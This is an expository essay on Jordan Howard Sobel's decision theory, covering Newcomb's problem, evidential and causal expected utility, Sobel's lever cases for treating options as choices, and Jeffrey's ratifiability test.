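# Jordan Howard Sobel on Maximizing over Actions and over Choices in Newcomb's Problem

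## Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility, 1965 to 1982

Decision theory is about how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its best-known rule is to maximize expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of how good its possible outcomes are (their utilities), weighted by how probable each one is. Under this rule, the rational option is the one with the highest expected utility. Jordan Howard Sobel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, developed this idea in the essays in *Taking Chances* (1994).

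One of those essays, "Expected Utilities and Rational Actions and Choices", first appeared in the journal *Theoria* in 1983. It concerns whether one should compute expected utility for an action or for choosing to do it, which the rule leaves unsettled. The two expected utilities can differ. A walker who chooses to jump across a stream may land in the water, while jumping across it by definition ends on the far bank, so the choice can have a lower expected utility than the action.

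When Sobel wrote, decision theorists were already arguing about what expected utility is. Much of that argument turned on a puzzle about two boxes.

### The puzzle and the evidential calculation

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it at a cocktail party, wrote about it in his dissertation and published an article on it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

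| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick said that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, but he gave no figure for its reliability. Later expositions often use 99%. For convenience, dollars can stand for utilities.

Many philosophers in 1969 knew expected utility in the form that Richard Jeffrey had given it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey called the quantity desirability. In the notation of Brad Armendt, the desirability of an action A with possible consequences C is

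V(A) = Σ P(C | A) × V(A & C),

where P(C | A) is the agent's probability for C conditional on A, that is, the probability that C has once one takes A as given. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it is not. With a 99% predictor the sums are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

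This is evidential expected utility, and it is much higher for taking one box than for taking both. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, taking one box has the higher value whenever that accuracy is above 50.05%, so the predictor need not be close to 99% reliable.

Yet there is a simple argument for taking both boxes. The predictor has already acted. If the million is in the box, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is therefore the dominant option, because it does better than the alternative in each state of the world that the agent cannot influence.

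The clause about influence is needed to exclude bad arguments like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. The reasoning is bad because studying affects whether he passes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice does not affect the contents of the boxes, which are fixed before he chooses. Nozick therefore had a case in which two respectable principles conflict. The *Preface to this edition* (2016), in the reissue of a book by Ellery Eells, a defender of Jeffrey's approach, describes the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's expected utility and dominance.

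The story is fanciful, but more realistic cases can share its structure, in which an inferior action is correlated with a good state but does not cause it. Suppose that a medical condition causes both a pleasant habit and a later illness. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike has the same structure, since each player's cooperation is a sign of the other's but does not cause it.

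### The causal formula

A way to reconcile the two principles came in a private letter. Robert Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written on 21 May 1972, contains the proposal to replace the conditional probability in the formula with the probability of a conditional statement, "if I were to do A, then S would be the case". Stalnaker had earlier given an account of when such statements are true: roughly, when S holds in the possible world most like ours in which one does A. Writing the conditional as A > S, and u for the utility of an outcome, the new quantity is

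U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S).

Stalnaker justified the change by arguing that an action can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for acting.

To apply the formula to the boxes, let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. The agent may have no idea what p is. Since taking one box cannot put money in or remove it, "if I took one box, the million would be there" has probability p, and so has "if I took both boxes, the million would be there". Hence:

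- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both boxes come out ahead by $1,000 whatever p is. A few values show how this sum relates to the evidential one.

| p | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The two evidential figures are in different rows of the table. Jeffrey's formula compares the $990,000 at the bottom left with the $11,000 at the top right, because it uses a different probability for the million with each option. A causal theorist holds that an agent must compare the options within one row, because the choice doesn't change which row the agent is in.

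An agent who reasons this way can still take the evidence into account. Stalnaker pointed out that someone who has taken both boxes should then bet on not getting the million. If they had taken only one box, the rational bet would have been that the million was there. Choosing differently would have changed the fair odds, but not whether the million was there. Stalnaker's formula also handles cases where a correlation is partly causal and partly merely evidential. Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Only the causal part of the correlation should count when he decides whether to smoke.

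Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978. They used V for the evidential quantity, which measures how welcome the news of an action would be, and U for the causal quantity, which measures how well the action serves the agent's ends. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

Their version can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an absurd bet in which one pays $100 for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if one took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, each gets probability zero, and the bet has an expected utility of zero, no worse than declining it. Brian Skyrms (1980) and David Lewis (1981) avoided the problem by averaging over hypotheses about matters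 beyond the agent's control. Lewis's hypotheses specify whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two of them, "the million is there whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the calculation is the same as before.

### Sobel's version

Sobel belongs to the same generation. The references in Sobel (1985), in *Circumstances and dominance in a causal decision theory*, include an unpublished working paper on rational agency from 1978, revised in 1979. His basic formula dispenses with separate states and outcomes and uses whole possible worlds W, complete ways that things might go:

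U(A) = Σ P(A > W) × u(W).

For each world, we multiply the probability that action A would lead to it by the world's value, and then we add up the products. A world includes whatever the agent does in it, so only worlds in which the agent performs A add anything to the sum. If we ignore everything but the money, taking both boxes could lead to a world worth $1,001,000, with probability p, or to one worth $1,000, with probability 1 − p. The sum is again p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

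To allow for chance, Sobel added a probability to the conditional, so that it reads "if A were the case, then W might be the case, with a chance of x." With this change, the coin bet has the correct value, a loss of $99.50.

A sound measure of expected utility should not depend on which states one uses to describe a problem. One can describe Newcomb's problem, for example, with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Dominance then favors neither choice, since taking one box is better if the prediction is right ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and taking both is better if it is wrong ($1,001,000 against $0). Another advantage of working with worlds is that it meets this requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sobel proved that his sum over worlds equals a sum over any set of exclusive and exhaustive states, provided that one specifies the utilities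 of the outcomes suitably.

Sobel counted his conditional true if its consequent already holds and would still hold if one did A, or if the consequent would come about as a causal consequence of A. Schwarz (2021), in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that this causal restriction either rules nothing out or rules out some worlds to which the action would lead. In the first case, the theory is the same as Stalnaker's and Gibbard and Harper's. In the second, the probabilities add up to less than 1, which moves the expected utility towards zero. An agent who cares only about doing A, and gives every world with A in it the value 1, would then find that doing A has an expected utility below 1. The objection looks right, but it does little harm to the theory, since Schwarz suspects that Sobel did not intend to strengthen the ordinary conditional, and one can drop the restriction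 and keep the formula.

### One box or both

People who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about whether to take one box or both. According to Slate, readers who wrote letters about the puzzle favored one box by five to two. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

The argument for taking one box is that, as everyone can foresee, people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Lewis named this argument after the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" in his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* and answered it on behalf of two-boxers. They never had a choice about whether to have a million, because it wasn't there when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. A one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could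 have taken both boxes and left with $1,001,000.

Lewis did not think this reply should convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded that they could not. A predictor might promise the million to whoever makes the choice that is irrational by the evidential standard. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box becomes excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational by that standard. The same happens if the choice is taking both. If the two options tie, nobody gets the million, but then taking both is better by a thousand, so they do not tie. Because every case ends in contradiction, an evidential theorist can consistently deny that rewards everyone foresees could go to the irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff.

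Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), grants that taking both boxes is best given the agent's situation, but thinks this is beside the point when taking one box clearly pays better as a policy. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, Schwarz replies that statistics about who ends up richer are relevant only if the people compared faced the same choice. First-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket as a way of getting rich.

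Schwarz adds a case, due to Frank Arntzenius, in which causal theorists do better on average. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before choosing a team, the bettor learns from a perfect predictor whether the bet will win. If it will win, betting on the Red Sox wins $1 more than betting on the Yankees, and if it will lose, betting on the Red Sox loses $1 less. So an evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal theorist bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Ahmed replies that a choice should be judged by what is foreseeable on the agent's evidence at the time, and that an agent who knows the bet will win foresees a larger gain from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that this reply assumes the evidential theory it is meant to defend.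 He admits that his own way of sorting the cases, by holding fixed whatever the agent cannot control, has no neutral justification either. Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), likewise concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the matter.

Causal theorists can accept that someone who expects to meet the predictor should become, in advance, the kind of person who takes one box. They deny only that taking one box is rational once the prediction has been made, and they deny this even if the predictor is infallible. Sobel argued that a one-boxer would still have done better in that case by taking both boxes.

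Not everyone who prefers Jeffrey's formula takes one box. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) lists the available responses, from the defiant "Just one box for me, thank you" to the view that only a causal theory can get all such cases right. Two other responses fall between these. Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that self-aware agents who apply the evidential theory properly will take both boxes. Jeffrey added a test of ratifiability in 1983, which an option passes if it still looks best on the supposition that one has finally chosen it.

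### What the letter A stands for

Each of these formulas ranks a given set of options, but none determines what may count as an option. In the payoff table, A is an action, either taking one box or taking both. In the usual telling, however, the predictor forecasts a choice. Substituting choices for actions is harmless as long as the agent is certain to take whatever they choose, because choosing both boxes and taking both boxes would then lead to the same worlds with the same probabilities.

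Without that certainty, Sobel's sum gives different values for the action and the choice. If A is the action of taking both boxes, the sum covers only worlds in which the agent takes both. If A is the choice to take both, the sum must also cover worlds in which the agent chooses both but then drops a box or changes their mind on the way to the table.

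## Sobel's argument for evaluating choices, 1983, and later objections

An action and the choice to do it can have different expected utilities even when the agent has no fear of bungling the action. Someone who pulls a lever now may have chosen only that pull, or may have chosen it together with another pull a minute later. The first pull looks the same from the outside in either case, but a person who has chosen only that pull can still respond to its result, and that freedom may be worth money. Sobel's 1983 argument depends on this possibility, which does not arise when someone takes one box or two and has no further choice to make.

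Sobel considered three rules that treat the options as outward actions, rejected each, and concluded that the options are choices. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, sets out the argument and quotes both of its main examples at length. The page numbers he cites (202 and 209 to 212) fit the revised reprint in *Taking Chances*, not the journal version.

### Open actions and overlapping options

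Under all three rules, an action is an option only if it is what Sobel calls certainly open, meaning that the agent is sure of being able to make it certain now. Being able to do it is not enough. In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz imagines Bob, who correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob can turn on the light by pressing it, but he isn't sure of that, and a sensible evaluation has to allow for whatever else the button might do. "Turning on the light by pressing the button" leaves those possibilities out, so it should not be one of his options.

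The word "now" also matters. Mullen discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to write a chapter for an anthology. Accepting and writing would be best, and accepting without writing would be worst, but he knows that if he accepts he will never write the chapter. Nothing will stop him from writing it, so in one sense he can accept and write. But he can do nothing today to ensure that he will, so accepting and writing is not certainly open.

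If a theory counts accepting and writing as an option anyway, the professor ought to accept and write. A colleague might be just like him except that she is unsure of living long enough to write. She is not certain that she can accept and write, even in the looser sense, so her only options are accepting and declining, and she ought to decline. Mullen finds it unacceptable that doubt about survival should determine whether a professor has to take her own procrastination into account. If only what the agent can settle now counts as an option, both professors ought to decline.

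The options must also be real alternatives. In another of Mullen's examples, Jill can buy jumpers of several colors and wants a red one. If "buy a red jumper" and "buy a jumper" are both options, the first may have the higher expected utility. Under a theory that prescribes the best option and forbids the rest, Jill must then buy a red jumper and not buy a jumper, which is impossible. Sobel assumed that no option includes another, where one action includes another if the agent cannot do the first without doing the second. For example, pulling a lever twice includes pulling it once. According to Mullen, Sobel gave no reason for his assumption, but the argument about Jill is the usual one.

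Overlap between options causes more trouble in causal decision theory than in evidential theory. According to Schwarz (2020) in *Objects of Choice*, Sobel argued that in evidential theory an either-or option has the highest expected utility only if everything it covers does too, and that this fails in causal theory. The evidential value of "buy a jumper" is an average over the jumpers Jill might buy, so it can equal the maximum only if buying each of those jumpers has that value. Its causal value depends on which jumper she would buy. If she would buy the red one, "buy a jumper" scores as high as "buy a red jumper", even though it also covers buying the grey one.

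The most permissive of the three rules accepts any set of certainly open actions in which none includes another, as long as adding any further action would create an overlap. But a single situation can then have several such sets. Mullen illustrates this with Nim, a driver in a congested lane who is going to change lanes illegally. Given that he will, he should accelerate to avoid slowing down the other lane. If he stayed in his lane, accelerating would send him into the truck in front. The best thing he could do is stay in his lane and not accelerate.

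One permitted set contains only accelerating and not accelerating. Since Nim will change lanes, accelerating scores higher. Another set combines each lane with each speed, and in that set staying in lane without accelerating scores highest. The rule therefore requires Nim both to accelerate and to stay in lane without accelerating. Sobel objected to this kind of conflict. Mullen can accept conflicting prescriptions if they come from different sets, but he rejects the rule because Nim plainly ought not to accelerate.

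### The first lever case

Nim's predicament suggests that one should describe actions as specifically as possible. Sobel distinguishes between minimal actions, which an agent begins and completes at the first moment after the choice, and extended actions, which include something done later. An action is fully specific if no other certainly open action includes it. Under Sobel's next rule, the options are the fully specific actions, including extended ones. Nim then has only four options, the combinations of lane and speed, and the rule gives the right answer.

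Sobel's first lever case is a counterexample to this rule. An agent must pull exactly one of two levers, a and b, at each of two times. The agent thinks two payoff patterns are equally likely. Either a pays nothing and b pays $3 per pull, or a pays $2 per pull and b pays nothing. Pulling b first disables a, so the second pull must also be b. If he starts with a, he can settle both pulls in advance or leave the second one open. He is sure that if he leaves it open, he will learn from the first pull which lever pays and will pull that one.

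| | a pays $0, b pays $3 | a pays $2, b pays $0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | $0 | $4 | 2 |
| a, then b | $3 | $2 | 2.5 |
| b, then b | $6 | $0 | 3 |
| a, with the second pull left open | $3 | $4 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the agent pulls a and leaves the second pull open. He ends up pulling either a twice or a and then b, depending on what he learns, so the row adds no new sequence of pulls. The rule admits only the first three rows, because the longer sequences include the single pull of a. It therefore requires the agent to pull b twice, for an expected $3, when he could start with a, see what happens, and expect $3.50. Sobel argues that the rule closes options the agent ought to leave open.

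### The second lever case

The last of Sobel's three rules instead compares only what the agent does first. The options are the fully specific minimal actions, which here are the first pull of a and the first pull of b. This works in the first lever case. The agent is sure that after pulling a he would use what he had learned, so a scores 3.5 and b scores 3.

In the second case, lever a pays $5 and lever b pays $1. Before the second pull, a random device adds a $10 bonus to one of the levers, with equal chances, so that it pays $15 if it is a and $11 if it is b. If the agent pulls b first, a clear signal tells him which lever has the bonus, and he is sure that he would follow the signal whatever he had resolved beforehand. If he pulls a first, the signal is so late, unclear and brief that he has only an even chance of reading it correctly and acting on it. He can commit in advance to following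 a first pull of a with either a or b. But he is sure that if he chose only the first pull of a, he would go on to gamble on the unclear signal.

| What the agent chooses | Bonus on a | Bonus on b | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a both times | $20 | $10 | 15 |
| a, then b | $6 | $16 | 11 |
| Only the first pull of a | $13 on average | $13 on average | 13 |
| Only the first pull of b | $16 | $12 | 14 |

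The $13 is the $5 from the first pull plus an average of $8 from the gamble. With the bonus on a, for instance, the agent gets $15 if he reads the signal correctly and $1 if he doesn't. Gambling is unwise because a second pull of a would bring $10 on average. In this case the agent ought to protect himself by committing to a both times, which scores 15. But the rule about minimal actions leaves the second pull open, so it compares 13 for a with 14 for b and recommends b.

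The rule about fully specific actions gives the right answer in the second case. Its options there are pulling a twice, pulling a and then b, and pulling b once (since the agent cannot settle what follows b), which score 15, 11 and 14 respectively. So each rule gives the right answer in the case where the other fails. Allowing both extended and minimal actions as options would work in both cases, but Sobel's assumption rules this out, because pulling a twice includes pulling a.

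Choices do not overlap in this way. If an agent's choice at a given moment consists of everything he settles then, choosing only the first pull excludes choosing both pulls, even though making both pulls includes making the first. All the rows in each table can therefore belong to one set of options. In the first case the best choice is the first pull of a alone, at 3.5. In the second it is to pull a both times, at 15.

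### A rival that admits every action

Much depends on the assumption that options never include one another, and Mullen does not think the argument about Jill supports it. Instead of restricting the options, the theory could prescribe both the best option and whatever that option includes. Jill then ought to buy a red jumper and, in doing so, to buy a jumper, and these requirements do not conflict.

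This allows a theory that Sobel did not consider, on which every certainly open outward action, whether minimal or extended, is an option. The theory gives the right answer in both lever cases, because the first pull of a scores highest in one and pulling a twice scores highest in the other. Sobel's examples alone therefore do not establish that options are choices.

Mullen's answer to this rival is that outward actions are too coarse, since the same action can result from different choices. In the first lever case, Sobel stipulated that if the agent were to pull a, he would leave the second pull open. Suppose instead that the agent gives a probability of 0.35 to committing himself to a both times, which is worth only 2. The first pull of a then scores, at best,

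0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 3.5 = 2.975.

That is less than the 3 for pulling b, so the rival theory recommends b. It does so whenever the probability of that commitment is above one third. Yet the agent can still make the choice of a alone, which is worth 3.5.

A defender of the rival view could reply that agents should take their own failings into account, as the agent does in the second lever case. But there he expects to fail in a later decision, and he can guard against that only by committing himself now. In Mullen's variant, the danger is that he will choose badly now. It would be odd for him to avoid lever a for fear of making the wrong choice about it when he could make the right one.

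Mullen has another example for evidential theorists. A man who pulls *b* both times gains and loses nothing. If he pulls *a* first, a random device determines the payoffs for the second pull, and he learns them before pulling again. Half the time *a* pays $100 and *b* pays nothing, and half the time *a* loses $240 and *b* loses $230. Even if he leaves the second pull open and then picks the better option, starting with *a* loses $65 on average (0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $230), so he ought to choose *b*.

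Suppose, though, that he is unsure what he would have decided about the second pull if he pulled a first. He gives a probability of one half to having left the second pull open, a quarter to having committed to a again, and a quarter to having committed to b. When he has left it open, he pulls a again only if a pays $100, so a pays $100 in three quarters of the cases in which he pulls it twice. The evidential expected utility of pulling a twice is therefore 0.75 × $100 − 0.25 × $240 = $15, which beats the $0 from b. Pulling a twice is evidence that the random device came out in his favor, but it is a poor choice. Adding choices to the list of options would not help as long as the action of pulling a twice stays on the list.

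### Rational choices and mistaken actions

Mullen concludes that, in ordinary cases, an agent's options are the decisions that the agent is certain of being able to make. It follows that decision theory assesses the rationality of choices, not of outward actions. Suppose a man knows that one box contains £1,000 and another £5,000, and that he may open only one. He decides on the £5,000 but forgetfully opens the wrong box. On Mullen's account, he has done what he ought to do. Most people would disagree, and Mullen accepts that this account makes rationality less demanding than one might have thought.

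The account has a similar consequence for sequences of actions. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple will pay 10 cents for each of three swaps and end up with the apple pie they started with, 30 cents poorer. Brian Hedden, who also takes options to be decisions, argued in 2015 that if only decisions are rational or irrational, we cannot call the whole sequence irrational. One can still look for something wrong with the preferences, but the sequence itself is not an option that the agent should have rejected.

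### Choices that an agent may be unable to make

Hedden had argued in 2012 that an agent's options are decisions, using the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would have the highest expected utility of the things she can do, but she seriously doubts that she can. Schwarz quotes Hedden's verdict that she ought not to ford it. If the option is the decision to ford the creek, its expected utility includes the possibility that the water sweeps her away.

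The same difficulty arises for decisions, since Jane might also doubt whether she can make the decision. Hedden holds that on any attractive theory, the decisions an agent can make do not depend on outside facts that the agent may not know. His example is the view that one can decide to do something as long as one does not believe that the decision would fail. Schwarz finds the view hard to accept. If a demon is watching someone's brain, ready to strike as soon as a decision to turn left begins to form, that person cannot decide to turn left, however confident they are. Hedden grants this but holds that decision theory does not apply to such cases. Schwarz replies that the mere possibility of such cases shows that what one can decide does depend on outside facts.

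In other work, Sobel avoided the mismatch by stipulating that rational agents are certain they can do something only if they can. Schwarz sees no reason to accept this stipulation. Mullen deals with mistaken certainty by prescribing instead that agents do as much of the best option as they can. On this view, if a smoker's best option is deciding to quit and addiction makes that decision impossible, there is nothing the smoker ought to do.

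Uncertainty is harder to deal with than mistaken certainty. Mullen adapts Hedden's hiker into Brenda, who thinks there is an even chance that a demon will strike her down just before she can decide to ford the creek. Her alternative is to go home and watch television, which she likes only slightly less than hiking on. Suppose hiking on is worth 10 to her, television 9, and the demon's blow −1,000. In every situation in which she decides to ford the creek, the demon has spared her. So that decision scores 10, against 9 for going home, and the calculation ignores the chance that the demon will strike.

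Mullen proposes that in such cases the option is the conditional that if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to. This can be true even if the demon strikes. With even chances, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, so she ought to go home. The verdict is sensible, but Mullen has to allow that decision theory may sometimes recommend a conditional, which is neither an action nor a choice.

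### The marksman

Schwarz raises a further objection, using an example from Jeffrey. An experienced marksman aims at a distant target, adjusting his stance and the direction of his rifle for the wind. He controls these adjustments, and his aims and information explain them, so he is in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of his joints. The description "deciding to shoot at the target" fits all of these choices equally well. "Deciding on joint configuration V" picks out one, but he has no idea which configuration that is. If deciding on V were one of his options, he would be irrational not to win a prize offered for choosing it.

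Schwarz objects to the suggestion that the marksman chooses only to aim at the target and that his body does the rest, since pointing the rifle one way and not another is voluntary. He adds that even with a simple choice between left and right, agents may not be certain what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. If agents must be certain that their options are open to them, these doubts can rule out choices as well as actions.

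Schwarz's own solution also treats options as choices, but it does not describe them. He imagines a robot that moves by sending commands to its motors. The robot represents each command by a proposition that serves as a bare label, and it learns how probable various movements are given each label. Given one label, it may expect to move left with probability 0.8 and to stay in place with probability 0.2, and it can revise these figures if the floor becomes slippery. The labels are the robot's options. An agent who chooses becomes certain of a label, which is harmless because the label carries no information of its own about the world. The marksman has as many labels as he has ways of holding his rifle, even if he could not put any of them into words.

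This solves the problem of fine control and removes the need for certainty about one's limbs or willpower, but it does not help Brenda. Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and he admits that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that they lack it. He thinks that ordinary descriptions of actions are nearly always enough for everyday purposes, but that options should be described as decisions when it matters what the agent intends as well as what the agent does. Sobel's lever cases are of this kind, so his verdicts about them can stand even if the marksman's options need labels.

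## Jeffrey's ratifiability and the gap between choosing and acting

In Newcomb's problem, the choice of both boxes and the action of taking them can differ in value only if the agent might fail to carry the choice out. As an illustration, suppose that agents carry out 99% of their choices and slip into the other action 1% of the time. The predictor forecasts the choice with 99% reliability, and the slips have nothing to do with the forecast. Let p again be the agent's probability that the million is there. The causal expected utilities of the two choices are:

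- Choosing one box: p × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $10
- Choosing both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $990

Choosing both boxes is better by $980, whatever the predictor forecast. The evidential figures use 0.99 for the million in the first sum and 0.01 in the second:

- Choosing one box: $990,000 + $10 = $990,010
- Choosing both boxes: $10,000 + $990 = $10,990

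So each theory gives the same verdict about choices as about actions. Choices can help with Newcomb's problem only if they have some role other than replacing actions in the formula.

Jeffrey continued to rank actions by their desirability, but on the supposition that the agent has already made a final choice. He proposed this in a 1981 paper, "The Logic of Decision Defended", and in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. His slogan, which Sobel quotes, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

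### The definition

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, complains that Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely within his own system. Sobel had supplied a definition in 1986. Write a* for the choice to do a. The desirability of an action b, on the supposition that the agent has finally chosen a, is

Des(b | a*) = Σ P(W | b & a*) × u(W),

where the sum covers all the worlds W in which the agent does b. An action a is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative b,

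Des(a | a*) ≥ Des(b | a*).

The agent supposes that he has chosen a and then asks whether doing a still looks at least as good as doing anything else.

The formula requires choices to be distinct from actions. To test one-boxing, the agent must calculate the desirability of taking both boxes given a choice of one. This requires probabilities conditional on his having chosen one box and taken both. If he is certain to do what he chooses, these probabilities are undefined, because the ratio that defines them has a denominator of zero. According to Rabinowicz's *Om ratifikationismen* (1985), Jeffrey therefore assumed that each alternative keeps a positive probability, however small, whatever the agent finally chooses.

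An agent who fails to perform the chosen act cannot have changed his mind, because a final choice is by definition one the agent will not revise. In Jeffrey's examples, a prisoner who has chosen to confess might die or have a stroke first, and one who has chosen to stay silent might confess because someone has secretly given him sodium pentothal, the "truth drug".

### Why two-boxing passes the test

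The proposal relies on the fact that a choice is usually as good a sign of hidden facts as the action that follows it. Rabinowicz describes the choice as screening off the action: once the agent supposes the choice, learning what he then does tells him nothing more about the opaque box. This is true in the illustration above, because the predictor forecasts choices and the slips have nothing to do with the forecast. The desirabilities are:

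| Supposed final choice | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing is not ratifiable, because someone who has finally chosen one box would do better to slip and take both. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because someone who has finally chosen both boxes has no reason to prefer taking one. Each row uses a single probability of the million for both actions, as the causal calculation does, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead in each row.

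Jeffrey thus reached the causal theorist's verdict without using any causal notion in the formula. Sobel considered this a fairly conservative revision of the evidential theory, since its only new basic notion is a choice that is distinct from the action and comes before it.

Jeffrey's own example was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each gets four years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Counting years in prison as negative utilities, a prisoner's payoffs are:

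| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is the dominant option. But if each prisoner regards his own choice as a strong clue to the other's, staying silent has a desirability close to −1 and confessing one close to −4, so Jeffrey's original rule recommends silence, which he considered bad advice. Suppose instead that once a prisoner takes his own choice as given, he sees what he actually does as irrelevant to what the other does. If he has chosen to confess, the other will almost certainly confess too, so confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10. If he has chosen to stay silent, confessing is worth about 0 and silence about −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable choice.

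### Slips that carry news

Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which the slips are no longer independent. Whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after he has chosen to is likely to work on the other prisoner as well, with the same effect. A prisoner who learned that he was about to stay silent in spite of his choice would then conclude that the other was going to stay silent too. Sobel gives the probabilities for both versions, and they lead to these approximate desirabilities:

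| Supposed final choice | Independent slips: confess | Independent slips: silent | Linked slips: confess | Linked slips: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | −10 | −4 | −1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

With linked slips, a prisoner who has chosen to confess finds silence more desirable, so silence is ratifiable and confessing no longer is. Jeffrey was still sure that the prisoner ought to confess, because confessing saves him prison time whatever the other prisoner does.

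One can change the Newcomb illustration in the same way, so that the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually take, slips included, and is right 99% of the time whatever the agent has chosen. Given a final choice of both boxes, taking both is now worth $11,000. Taking only one by accident is worth $990,000, because it would be a sign that the predictor had foreseen the accident and put the million in the box. The figures are the same given a final choice of one box, so only one-boxing is ratifiable. The figures also match those from the simple evidential calculation, because supposing a choice no longer removes the evidence that the action provides.

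The connection doesn't have to be this strong. Given a choice of both boxes, taking only one is more desirable than taking both if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 given up. For example, if the million has a probability of 1% when the agent chooses and takes both boxes, it's enough for the probability to be 1.2% when the agent chooses both but slips and takes one. With these stakes, Jeffrey's test gives the causal verdict only if the choice screens off the action almost perfectly.

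The causal theory still favors two-boxing in this version, for choices as well as for actions. Choosing both boxes is better than choosing one by about $500. The advantage is smaller than the earlier $980 because the forecast is now evidence about which slips are likely. If the million is there and the agent chooses both boxes, the predictor either correctly predicted a slip or wrongly predicted one. These are equally probable (0.01 × 0.99 and 0.99 × 0.01), so the agent has an even chance of taking only one box.

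### Jeffrey's retreat

Jeffrey believed in 1981 that ratifiability solved the problem, but by 1983 he had changed his mind. In the preface to the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he says that the new rule gives the right answers in many of the troublesome cases but "alas! not all", a phrase Sobel believes was inserted at the last minute. Sobel describes Jeffrey as having turned against his own doctrine. According to Rabinowicz, Jeffrey kept the test but explicitly limited it to cases in which the choice screens off the action. The limited rule avoids a wrong answer in van Fraassen's prisoners case only by giving no answer.

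Jeffrey called van Fraassen's version of the dilemma the more plausible one, but Sobel disagreed. The prisoner is nearly certain to do what he has finally chosen, and only something like a stroke or a drug could prevent him. It is hard to see why he would think this would happen to him if and only if it happened to the other prisoner. Sobel thought the objection held even if the variant was implausible, because the variant is possible, ratificationism gives the wrong answer in it, and a rule for which choices are rational has to get possible cases right. He also gave a case he considered more natural, about a cinema-goer who wants popcorn.

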